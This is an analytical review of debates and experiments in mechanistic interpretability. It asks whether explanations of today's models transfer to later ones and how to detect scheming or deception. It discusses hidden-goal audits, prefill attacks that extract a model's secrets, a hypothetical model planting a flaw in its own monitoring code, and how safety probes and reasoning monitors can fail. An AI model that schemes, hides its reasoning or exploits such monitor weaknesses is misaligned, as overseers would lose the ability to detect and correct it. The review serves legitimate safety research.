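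*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post from January 2026, traces the dispute to the lack of an agreed end goal for the field. This seems only partly right, since both sides would call it a success if interpretability exposed a scheming model. They also don't agree on how to tell, several years earlier, whether they are getting closer to that.

The DeepMind post also argues that when the model under study is far from future systems, most insights into it have no direct use and serve mainly to show which methods work. The team's verdict on its own hallucination study is an example. If the team is right, most of the content of today's explanations will have no direct use later, and defenders of a later payoff should mainly defend methods. The team expects contributions to method to beat baselines. It is more lenient with contributions to understanding, which must concern something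 relevant to safety but only have to make non-obvious predictions that come true.

Gao expects findings to accumulate as well. Researchers who fully understood a small model such as GPT-1 might see structures that recur in larger ones, and would learn a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. On this view, explaining a small model can be valuable even if the method never works on a large one.

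The DeepMind researchers respond to the objection that AGI may be nothing like a language model. If AGI comes soon, they say, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current models fairly closely. If it doesn't come soon, they say, much of today's interpretability work won't transfer anyway. They suggest that people who worry about this should study topics that have stayed relevant for years across different designs, such as superposition. This narrows the disagreement with Gao, who also wants knowledge that still applies when designs change.

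A commenter on the post disliked the whole style of reasoning. The commenter wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them, and that thinking only about the next ten years would have made it worse. That resembles Ngo's 2023 argument about electricity. The commenter added that an engineering approach to alignment may work, but people who rely on it are hoping to get lucky, whereas with a scientific approach they would know in advance that it would work. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work.

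The DeepMind researchers concede that pure curiosity sometimes leads to breakthroughs that focused work misses, and that time limits may prevent some of these breakthroughs. They disagree about how much of the field should be driven by curiosity. They think such work is over-represented because researchers enjoy it, so one more researcher will probably do more good on practical tasks. But they say it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. Their recommendation therefore depends partly on how many researchers already do each kind of work, which nobody has counted.

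### When a task stops tracking its goal

Proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. The DeepMind post gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it explicitly thinks that it should lie. The detector could get an excellent score on a benchmark full of such cases and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

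The team sees a similar problem in one of its favourite tasks. Researchers at Anthropic hid a goal in a model and asked others to find it, giving them a dataset that included some of the documents used to train the goal into the model. Some of the successful solutions were essentially sophisticated searches for suspicious documents. The team doubts that such a search would work on a model whose goal had arisen by accident.

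One exchange under the post shows how drift could make a simple method look better than it is. A prefill attack forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret is" and lets it continue. The team reported that this extracted secrets from current models better than any other known method, including those that use the model's internals. A commenter expected it to fail as models become more capable and learn to recognise it. Researchers could test this now by teaching a model about prefill attacks and repeating the comparison, and methods that use internals might then outperform prefill attacks.

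This is one of the better arguments for a later payoff, because it includes a particular baseline, a reason to expect that baseline to fail, and a proposed test. It also depends on an artificial model, which the team treats with caution. A member of the team replied that a model organism suits a specific problem researchers already expect, but that people who explore one freely can't assume their findings hold for other models. The post applies the same higher standard to work on toy models and very small language models.

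The team's remedy for drift is to keep questioning its own proxies by asking how each could diverge from the real goal and testing methods on different data. This is sensible but incomplete, since researchers can only look for the differences they think of. Another commenter proposed letting researchers work on problems without a good proxy if they explained why a proxy is hard to find and why the work is worth doing anyway. The commenter added that this would be a much higher bar, because it depends on long chains of argument that others find hard to check.

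Another worry is that the tasks work as intended but crowd out everything else. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two imaginary scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for whether they have improved a chosen result. It argues that people come to recognise only improved results as progress, even though a project can in theory score on both. Researchers then have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing against people who skip that work.

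*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* uses the example of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, in which a language model turns activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledged that users can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the model may describe things the activation doesn't contain. The post concludes that the tool fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety monitor. The criticism of it as an explanation is fair, but on monitoring the post shows only that the tool could mislead people. It cites no test in which the tool did worse than a simpler method. Unreliable descriptions can still give an auditor ideas to check in other ways.

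The DeepMind rules also give work aimed at understanding more protection than the post suggests, since a project like the one on "Wait" can succeed through a correct prediction alone. Reviewers, funders and managers may not accept a correct prediction as enough, though, and the post's pessimism about this seems reasonable.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they allow

Orgad and colleagues ask for something broader than better results on safety tasks, and an explanation can meet their standard without producing a fix. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights that inform actions outside interpretability, and they define an action as a decision that someone would not have made without the insight. An insight might lead a developer to clean a dataset or change a training method, a doctor to distrust a diagnosis, or a regulator to refuse to license a system.

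They rank work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action it proposes. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" ranks low, and exact instructions rank high. Validation is how well tests support the claim that the action helps. Methods for editing facts stored in a model rank high on both dimensions. Some proposals for deciding when to trust a model's scientific predictions are concrete, but nobody has tested them.

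Work can also rank low on both dimensions and still matter. In 2021 Mor Geva, one of the paper's co-authors, and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches patterns and returns information. They recommended no action, but their account encouraged other researchers to find where models store facts and then edit those facts. The explanation had a small deferred payoff, since it helped lead to a method within a year or two. The value of that payoff is less clear, because Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 post called ROME, one of the best-known editing methods, very misleading.

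The paper's evidence that the field has a problem is modest. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions drew a complaint from at least one reviewer that the work was not actionable enough. An earlier study found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom credit them with a change to training, design or evaluation. Orgad and colleagues blame incentives, saying that researchers can publish a new method without showing a use for it, while reviewers may dismiss a useful application as engineering.

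For work that changes what a model does, they propose four criteria. The hallucination study shows how demanding these are.

| Criterion | What it asks | The "known" and "unknown" name features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard baselines | Does it beat prompting or light fine-tuning? | Not compared in the main text |
| Faithfulness | Does intervening on the part change the behaviour as predicted? | Yes: steering changed how often the model declined to answer |
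| Generalisation | Does it hold on other inputs, designs and sizes without a new search? | Partly: features found in the base model worked in the chat model, but Llama needed its own search |
| Specificity | Does unrelated behaviour stay the same? | No: the model also declined a question about a famous player |

Generalisation matters most if the payoff is expected on future models. Orgad and colleagues suggest testing it by moving a circuit or feature from a small model to a large one, or from a toy setting to a frontier model. A finding that fails this test offers little for the future, even if it beats every baseline today. One that passes but loses to prompting may still be worth keeping, and this is the case that defenders of a later payoff care about. Orgad and colleagues' checklist doesn't settle it, because it includes both generalisation and comparison with baselines without ranking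 them.

The paper adds that explanations meant for people should also be understandable, help users make better decisions, and stay the same when someone repeats the analysis or slightly changes the input. An accurate explanation can still fail because the doctor or regulator using it can't understand it.

Orgad and colleagues also consider exploratory work necessary. They tell Bau that they don't disagree with him and that they want to use actionability to judge the field as a whole. Bau's priorities are close to theirs. He divides his lab's work into catching deception, expanding what people can understand, and basic science. His essay defends basic science, but he considers expanding what people can understand the most important aim and thinks the field neglects it. His example is a study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught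 them to expert players. Orgad and colleagues rank that study high on both of their dimensions.

### Prediction and deception

Charbel-Raphaël doubted that interpretability would ever deliver most of the promised uses. His rule of thumb in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He applied this in particular to two arguments on Nanda's list, predicting future systems and catching deception.

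Nanda's example for prediction had been induction heads. Charbel-Raphaël replied that researchers had seen the sudden jump in ability from the outside, by measuring the model's errors during training and testing whether it could copy a random sequence. By looking inside, they learned only which components appeared at the same time. He said researchers had also noticed grokking before they explained it. In grokking, a model that has long since memorised its training examples suddenly becomes able to solve new ones. He also recalled that the image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell, and that two months later its rival Imagen could. Nobody had needed to explain the failure, he argued, and the next model would have arrived before anyone finished doing so.

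He asked whether there were counterexamples, and there now are some to the claim that interpretability only explains what people have already noticed. The entity features are one, and the DeepMind researchers list planning inside a model as another unexpected discovery. Orgad and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that use a model's internals to predict its errors on unfamiliar inputs. But these results all concern the model under study, and none is a forecast of a later model's abilities or failures, which Nanda argued interpretability would provide. That part of the objection still stands.

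Charbel-Raphaël called auditing for deception "out of reach" for several reasons. Whether a feature is dangerous depends on how it combines with others, so a feature that responds to guns may belong to a violent system or to one that merely recognises guns. Some of a system's reasoning may also take place outside the network, as when a model follows instructions in a book. And a deceptive model may have no deceptive thoughts. For example, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, yet do it when the chance comes. He quoted Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the seventh and eighth would help against deception. Charbel-Raphaël estimated that the field had reached the second.

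Charbel-Raphaël later accepted that "out of reach" was too strong. Investigators have used SAEs to find planted goals, and Anthropic examined activations in its safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That audit also suggests a partial answer to the cleaning robot example. Auditors don't have to find a plan if they can change the model's internal signal that it is being tested and then watch what it does. But Charbel-Raphaël still thought it was much simpler to look for deception without interpretability.

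Later work has also weakened his case against using a model as a "microscope". In 2023 he wrote that researchers had learned no fundamentally new chess ideas from AlphaZero's internals and that people learn from such programs by watching them play. The study by Schut and colleagues is a counterexample, but a narrow one, because chess has clear rules and a program far stronger than any person.

Charbel-Raphaël's alternative to interpretability has held up well so far. He expected that the first models capable of planning a catastrophe would have to write out their reasoning, and that people could monitor this text much more easily than the activations. The researcher Fabien Roger had put the chance of roughly this at 20 per cent, while he said 60. Models that reason in writing have since become common. In a companion to its December 2025 post, Google DeepMind describes reading their reasoning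 as imperfect but surprisingly helpful, especially for the most complex tasks.

The same post calls this a fragile advantage. Changes to training could make the written reasoning less honest, and the team thinks developers will probably move to models that reason in lists of numbers, which hold far more information than words. Interpretability researchers would then have no text to read and would have to translate the numbers. Charbel-Raphaël saw this risk too and wanted developers to keep models reasoning in plain English. His argument works only as long as they do. If they stop, the best current baseline disappears, as defenders of a later payoff have always said baselines would. But the team adds that it is hard to prepare for this because nobody knows which of today's experimental models resemble the ones that will matter.

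### A terabyte in a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott give a more general reason for doubt in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't say why they chose one parking space over another.

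They also argue that an advanced model is probably too large to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they write, the model was probably far bigger than it needed to be. An explanation that short can cover only the main patterns, so it leaves out the rare cases in which no simple rule works, which are often the cases in which a system becomes dangerous.

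This is a good argument against a short account of everything a model does, but a weaker one against an explanation of one behaviour. The entity features, for example, take only a sentence to describe. But they don't show which particular answer will be wrong, which illustrates the loss Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind.

Potts replies to this pessimism by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He says they should be easier to understand than living things, and that biologists seem undaunted. Researchers can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a brain, but this access doesn't make the networks simpler. Biology has also produced many useful treatments from partial knowledge, so the comparison is a better argument for seeking partial understanding than for seeking complete understanding.

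The rest of the essay lists disappointing results. Pictures of what activates a single neuron, popular from 2015, often turned out to be abstract and hard to interpret. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a model's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until a team tried another dataset. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, does one task. They found components that seemed responsible, but these did worse when the format of the question changed slightly. The last example is SAEs.

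Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should plan on the assumption that the approach will fail. In a comment on the DeepMind post later that year, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". But in most of these cases, a result looked good until somebody tested it properly, which is a reason for stricter tests as well as smaller budgets. The essay opens by claiming that the field has given no insight into how AI behaves. That was already too strong, since the entity study had come out the year before. Its claim about practical returns is harder to dispute. The main success that the DeepMind researchers cite from later in 2025 is Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness, which used a simple steering vector and a very incomplete understanding of the model.

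Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which works with patterns across many neurons rather than individual neurons and circuits. So their AI Frontiers essay is not an argument against looking inside models. They note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that single components explain little. But higher-level methods can do worse than baselines too. In AxBench, a simple steering vector did far worse than prompting. And when such a method does succeed, it often leaves the mechanism unexplained, so its success wouldn't show that mechanistic explanations pay off later.

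### An understanding that no person holds

The commenter who told Gao that full understanding was probably impossible argued that being certain of even one answer about a model takes more detail than a person can keep in mind. This reason is much like the argument about size.

Nanda's team avoids the problem by choosing goals that don't require certainty. The team writes in its companion post that interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights and poor at being complete or precise. Suppose a frontier model inserts a security flaw into the code that monitors it. The developers need to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because the two call for completely different responses. Investigators can answer that with enough evidence about one incident, without proving that the model is safe in general. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".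 The approach gives up on finding grounds for trusting a model that has done nothing suspicious, which is what many ambitious researchers most wanted.

Others would keep the goal of complete understanding but start with small models. A reader of Gao's post proposed completely explaining models with one layer, then two, then four. This would at least show how fast the difficulty grows, though a frontier model would still be too big for one person to understand completely.

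*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, proposes training specialised AI assistants that understand another model completely and answer people's questions about it. It drops the assumption that a person has to understand the model. Researchers could measure progress by how well an assistant performs, and the method would improve as AI improves. The commenter under Gao's post had excluded this option by asking for a human who could answer without delegating to another system.

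Delegation solves the problem of size but makes the explanations harder to trust. An assistant may describe things that aren't there, as Anthropic warned about its natural language autoencoders, and people can only check it on questions whose answers they already know. Those questions are proxy tasks, so they can differ from what people need to know. If developers trained a new assistant for each new model, they would also have less use for the circuits and features that people have explained by hand, except perhaps as test questions with known answers.

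## Whether explanations carry over to later and larger models

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described two possible futures for research on circuits. If different networks learn the same features and circuits, researchers can catalogue them once, as chemists did with the elements. If they don't, researchers will have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, quotes this passage and argues that the field still has no clear principles for deciding which findings about one model should hold for another. Olah and colleagues also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons transfer and researchers must learn the rest from scratch. The evidence since then mostly fits this case, but the lessons that transfer best are not the ones safety researchers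 most need.

### A finding, a method or a principle

People who say that interpretability will transfer may mean that its findings, methods or principles will. A finding is a claim about one model, such as that a certain direction in Gemma 2 2B activates on names unfamiliar to the model. A method is a procedure for producing findings, such as the SAE search that found that direction. A principle is a general claim about networks, such as superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions.

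In the hallucination study by Ferrando and colleagues, the method transferred from Gemma to Llama, but the Gemma features did not. The result is also some evidence that language models in general have an internal signal of whether they recognise a name, although two model families are a small sample.

If a method, a general principle or a specific circuit carries over to a new model, that is little evidence that the others will. A method can work on every model but produce different results for each. Researchers who know about superposition can expect the next model to have neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but they can't predict which things. A circuit may also recur in a larger model that is too big for the method that first found it.

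*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a fairly pure case of a method transferring between models. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts find partly different features, and the paper presents a classifier that predicts which features will reappear. The researchers fitted it on Pythia-70m, one of a family of small open models. It scored within 0.012 of each model's ceiling on other Pythia sizes, and lost 0.051 on GPT-2 small, which is from a different family. A developer could use such a classifier on a new model to decide which features to trust, but would still have to find out what those features mean.

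A finding can depend on the tool as well as the model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares attribution graphs, which are circuit diagrams drawn between SAE features, from SAEs trained with different random seeds. One SAE's features could rebuild 85 per cent of a graph made with the other, but only 47 per cent when limited to the features that its own selection step had picked for its graph. A researcher who sees a different circuit in a new model therefore has to rule out the possibility that the change of SAE alone could explain the difference.

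### Five ways to share a mechanism

Researchers have to define "same" before they can ask whether two models contain the same circuit. The numbering of a model's parts is arbitrary, so the third attention head in one model has no special relation to the third in another, even if both were trained on identical data. Trott borrows from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells across animals whose brains are wired differently, and proposes five senses in which models can share a mechanism. The table applies them to two kinds of attention head.

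| Sense | What the models share | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | Present at all four sizes tested, judging by where they attend | Present in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | The point in training when the parts appear | Very consistent | Similar |
| Positional | The layer or relative depth of the parts | Much less consistent | Similar relative depth |
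| Relational | How the parts connect to others | Not tested | Work together with previous-token heads |
| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Not tested | No evidence offered |

Trott considers function the minimum requirement and treats the other four as additional evidence. But two networks can produce the same outputs by different steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore separates explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from explanations that also match its activations layer by layer. The second kind matters more if an explanation is to be useful for future models, because two models that agree on today's inputs by different steps may produce different outputs on unfamiliar ones.

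Trott's own experiment is about heads that attend from each token to the one before it. These heads do something simple that helps any model predict text, so they ought to be an easy case. Trott took Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and used nine versions of each, which differed in the random seed. Each version had saved copies from 16 points in training. Trott gave every copy sentences from ten English stories and scored each head *h* on each sentence of *n* tokens:

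*R*_h = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *A*_h(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*

Here *A*_h(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of token *i*'s attention in head *h* that goes to the previous token, so a head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

Strong previous-token heads emerged at about the same time in models of all four sizes, around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to every seed of every size accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. The trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes.

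The head's position varied much more. In the smallest model, the head formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and across model sizes such heads tended only loosely to be near the middle. A record of where the heads are in one Pythia model would therefore be a poor guide to another, even though both were trained on the same text.

Larger models also developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly, and they resembled each other in timing more than smaller models did. Trott thinks this may fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that bigger models trained on more data converge on similar internal representations. If that is right, transfer should become easier as models grow. But the largest model in the experiment is tiny by current standards, and all the models come from one family with one training set. Trott also measured only where the heads attend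 and did not disable them to see what they contribute. He presents the experiment as a lower bound, a case where researchers should be able to generalise if they can do so at all.

Consistent timing is also more useful to developers than to outside auditors. A developer training a model can watch for a head to appear at the expected moment. An auditor usually has only the finished model and would benefit more from knowing where in it to look for the head.

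### Induction heads

Induction heads are the strongest known case of a mechanism that recurs across language models. Suppose a text contains "Wilson Brown" and later "Wilson" again. At "Brown", a previous-token head in an earlier layer stores the information that the preceding token was "Wilson". At the second "Wilson", an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Brown" and makes "Brown" more likely as the next token.

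Induction heads meet four of Trott's five criteria, and he suggests two reasons for their success. One is that they operate on sequences of tokens, which every language model has to predict, whereas researchers arrive at many proposed circuits by starting from a human category and looking for it in the model. The other is that an operation this simple can be part of something more abstract. Some induction heads, for example, match words of the same type as well as exact repetitions.

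The first reason suggests that explanations are more likely to last when they describe something that training rewards in every language model. Exploiting repetition is one example, because repetition occurs in almost any body of text. Training does not reward every model for developing the same hidden goal or way of deceiving people, so explanations of those failures may depend much more on how a developer trained a particular model. They would then be less likely to carry over to other models.

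There is also doubt about how much induction heads explain. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked them to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Disabling the heads made several models worse at it, and the heads appear in training at about the time the ability improves. Researchers have since disputed how directly the heads are involved, as Trott acknowledges, although the description of their simple copying behaviour has held up across models. Their role in in-context learning is what would make them important to a user or a safety team.

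Other circuits show some of the same regularity. Trott reports that Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models, including one that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that the timing roughly matched across sizes. In several studies, such specialisation began between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training. The match across sizes was encouraging early evidence that circuit research could scale, but it came from the same small model family that Trott used.

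### When a circuit fails on a reworded task

Before a circuit can transfer to another model, it ought to hold for its whole task in the model where researchers found it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* and found that circuits often don't hold for the whole task.

The researchers tested GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks that circuit researchers have studied for years. In the first, the model completes a sentence with the correct name from several. In the second, it reads which object is in which box and says what a given box contains. The third is addition, and the fourth is continuing a repeated sequence, which induction heads do. The researchers wrote 32 variants of these tasks that kept the problem the same but changed something superficial, such as the number of people in the sentence,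 active or passive voice, or letters in place of names.

For each variant they extracted a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They scored a circuit *C* by its faithfulness:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

In this formula, *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, *G* is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every part of the circuit disabled. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. They then ran each circuit on the other variants and counted a failure whenever the circuit scored worse than that variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain.

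| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing with the right name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Most of the pairs come from the box task, but even without it, only 15 of 35 did. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

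However, even the pairs in which neither circuit transferred typically shared 45 per cent of their combined connections, compared with about 3 per cent for two random sets of connections of the same size. In the large group of pairs where only one circuit transferred, that circuit may be a more general version of the other. These results are better evidence that models reuse parts in varying combinations than that they start afresh for each wording.

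The two variants run on the same weights and differ only in the prompt. A later model has different weights, different training and often a different design, so a circuit that fails when only the prompt changes is unlikely to carry over to it. The result also makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. If a circuit from an old model fails on a new one, the new model may work differently, or the researchers may have described only part of what the old one did.

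A circuit can also pass the standard test of faithfulness while combining two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks, the usual procedure returned a single circuit about as faithful to each task as a circuit made for that task alone. In Llama, its faithfulness was 0.92 for addition and 0.70 for boxes. Most of its connections also appeared in one or other of the separate circuits. Researchers who then find a similarly faithful circuit in a larger model could wrongly conclude that the two models share one mechanism.

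All nine sequence pairs transferred in both directions in all three models. This agrees with the other evidence on induction heads, though it is based on only three variants per model.

Some evidence suggests that larger models also contain more general components. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" after "marinated" or "friendly". They then put "kind of" between the two words, or moved the clue into a verb. The heads in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model worked poorly after such changes, but several in the 410-million-parameter model worked surprisingly well. If this trend continues at larger sizes, circuits found in large models should be more robust than those found in small ones. The fragile heads of the smallest models would then be a poor guide to large models, which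 is a problem for research that starts with toy models and works upwards.

### Probes after an update

Developers usually compress a model, fine-tune it or release an improved version rather than replace it with something entirely new. In principle, they could keep using a probe trained on the old model.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. Duan then changed the models but not the probes. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely lowered the score by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent. Large falls affected 57 per cent of the personal-information probes but only 8 per cent of the refusal probes.

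When Duan retrained a sample of probes on the updated models, the probes typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance. The models still represented the same distinctions internally, but along different directions. Of the three levels, the particular direction failed to carry over, while the method of training a probe and the broader finding that the information can be read from the model both carried over.

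In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes on real model releases. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts on the old model, then ran the same probe and threshold on the new one. In five of their tests, the new model was a new version of the old one.

| Update | Change in false alarms | Harmful prompts caught | Ranking score |
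|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B (base models) | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B (chat models) | × 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B | × 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | × 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

The ranking score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. It barely changed, so by the usual measure every probe transferred. Yet the Mistral probe went from catching three-quarters of harmful prompts to about a third, because the whole range of scores had shifted relative to the threshold. The ranking score doesn't measure that kind of shift. Choosing a new threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate of false alarms in the tests where Shire and Kim tried it, and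 it needed no new labels.

These are also easy tests of transfer, because each new model has the same size and internal dimensions as the old one. Shire and Kim excluded the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the two models' activations have different lengths, so a probe for one can't work on the other.

Evidence on reusing SAEs is more limited. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's published SAEs to copies of Gemma models with some of the weights removed. On Gemma 3 1B, the share of variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose from 1.1 per cent to 2.4 per cent when half the weights were removed carefully, and to 7.7 per cent when they were removed by a cruder method. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE failed to reconstruct 27 per cent even on the original model. However, a pruned copy is closely related to its original, and accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each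 feature still means the same thing.

### Carrying probes and steering vectors across models

When two models' activations don't correspond, researchers have to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's before they can transfer a direction between them. They fit the map by running the same ordinary text through both models, which requires no examples of the behaviour they care about.

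Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, transferred probes between six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families, which gave 30 combinations of source and target. They used 600 neutral sentences to map the source model's activations to the target's. Their preferred map is the rotation *R* that minimises Σ‖*R* *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ‖², where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the centred activations of the source and target on sentence *i*. They then applied *R* to a probe trained on the source and used it on the target.

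On three tasks where the answer depends only on the prompt, such as judging whether a request is unsafe or a maths problem is hard, the transferred probes kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of the above-chance performance of a similar probe trained on the target model. They kept 86 per cent when judging whether a statement is true. Maps that matched the neutral sentences more closely did worse on each of these tasks. Such maps shrink directions that matter little in ordinary text, but those directions contain some of the information a probe needs.

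The results were weaker when the answer depended on the model's own behaviour. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict when a model would drop its answer to agree with the user. Their standard probe's ranking score fell from 0.82 on the model it came from to 0.62 after transfer, where chance is 0.5. A simpler probe, built from the difference between two averages, fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the drop arose because different models give in on different prompts, so a probe that correctly predicts when one model gives in will give wrong answers about another. For the simpler probe, this accounted for about a third of the loss, and the rest came from the probe's direction itself. The test covered only 32 claims and four models, but it matters for the argument about later payoff because deception and scheming also depend on the model's own behaviour.

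Even successful transfers have limited practical value. A transferred probe performed about as well as one trained from scratch on the new model with only a few labelled examples: 4 for unsafe requests and 57 for hard maths problems. Alpman and Altun advise developers who still have the original labelled texts to retrain. Transfer is useful mainly when those texts are private or deleted.

Steering vectors have been transferred to even larger models. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a steering vector for Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model check its work less often while it reasons. Vitenko used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text and back. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the text to describe an ordinary next step instead, turned both versions into activations, and averaged the differences. Vitenko then used a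 fitted map to transfer the vector to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters.

On 400 standard maths problems, the direction shortened the output by 30 to 35 per cent in all four models. It lowered accuracy by 2.1 points in the smallest and by less than one point in the others. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer, so the effect didn't come from the maps alone. On the two larger models where Vitenko also built a conventional steering vector directly, the transferred direction shortened the output more.

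On 128 competition problems, however, accuracy fell by between 3 and 7 points at every size, so the side effect transferred along with the benefit. Harder problems probably need more of the checks that the direction suppresses, though Vitenko did not show that this was the cause. In the small model, Vitenko also tried a prompt asking for concise answers, which shortened the text somewhat less than the direction did and reduced accuracy on standard problems by less.

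Vitenko also tried to interpret the larger models using the small model's autoencoder. It reconstructed their activations much less well, scoring 0.33 and 0.39, compared with 0.63 on its own model. More seriously, its descriptions were mostly about the text both models had been given and only weakly reflected how the larger model differed, so even a fluent description could reveal almost nothing specific to that model. The steering vector, which works without an explanation, transferred better than the autoencoder.

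Most of these experiments therefore give little direct support to mechanistic explanation. The researchers moved a direction between models with a map fitted to unlabelled text, and they didn't need to know which parts of the network produce the direction or respond to it. The transfers do support the general principle that related models arrange many concepts in similar ways. That makes it more plausible that explanations could transfer too, but showing that they do requires testing the explanations themselves.

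### Changes in design and use

A circuit is made of specific parts of a network, so changes to those parts are more likely to break a circuit than a direction. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A circuit that passes through one expert may be irrelevant when a slightly different prompt goes to another. Steering acts on the stream of activations that all the experts share. In Vitenko's experiment, the direction came from a model that is not a mixture of experts, while the 30- and 235-billion-parameter models both are. The experiment therefore shows that a steering vector can still work after this change in architecture, but it provides no evidence that a circuit can.

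State-space models differ more from transformers, the attention-based design behind nearly all the models discussed so far. They read text by updating a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at individual tokens. A pure state-space model has no attention heads, so Trott's results on the position of previous-token heads can't apply to it, although the model might do the same job in another way. Alpman and Altun included a hybrid, Qwen3.5-9B, that mixes attention with layers related to state-space layers, and their method still worked well across the group. None of these transfer experiments includes a pure state-space model, and Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

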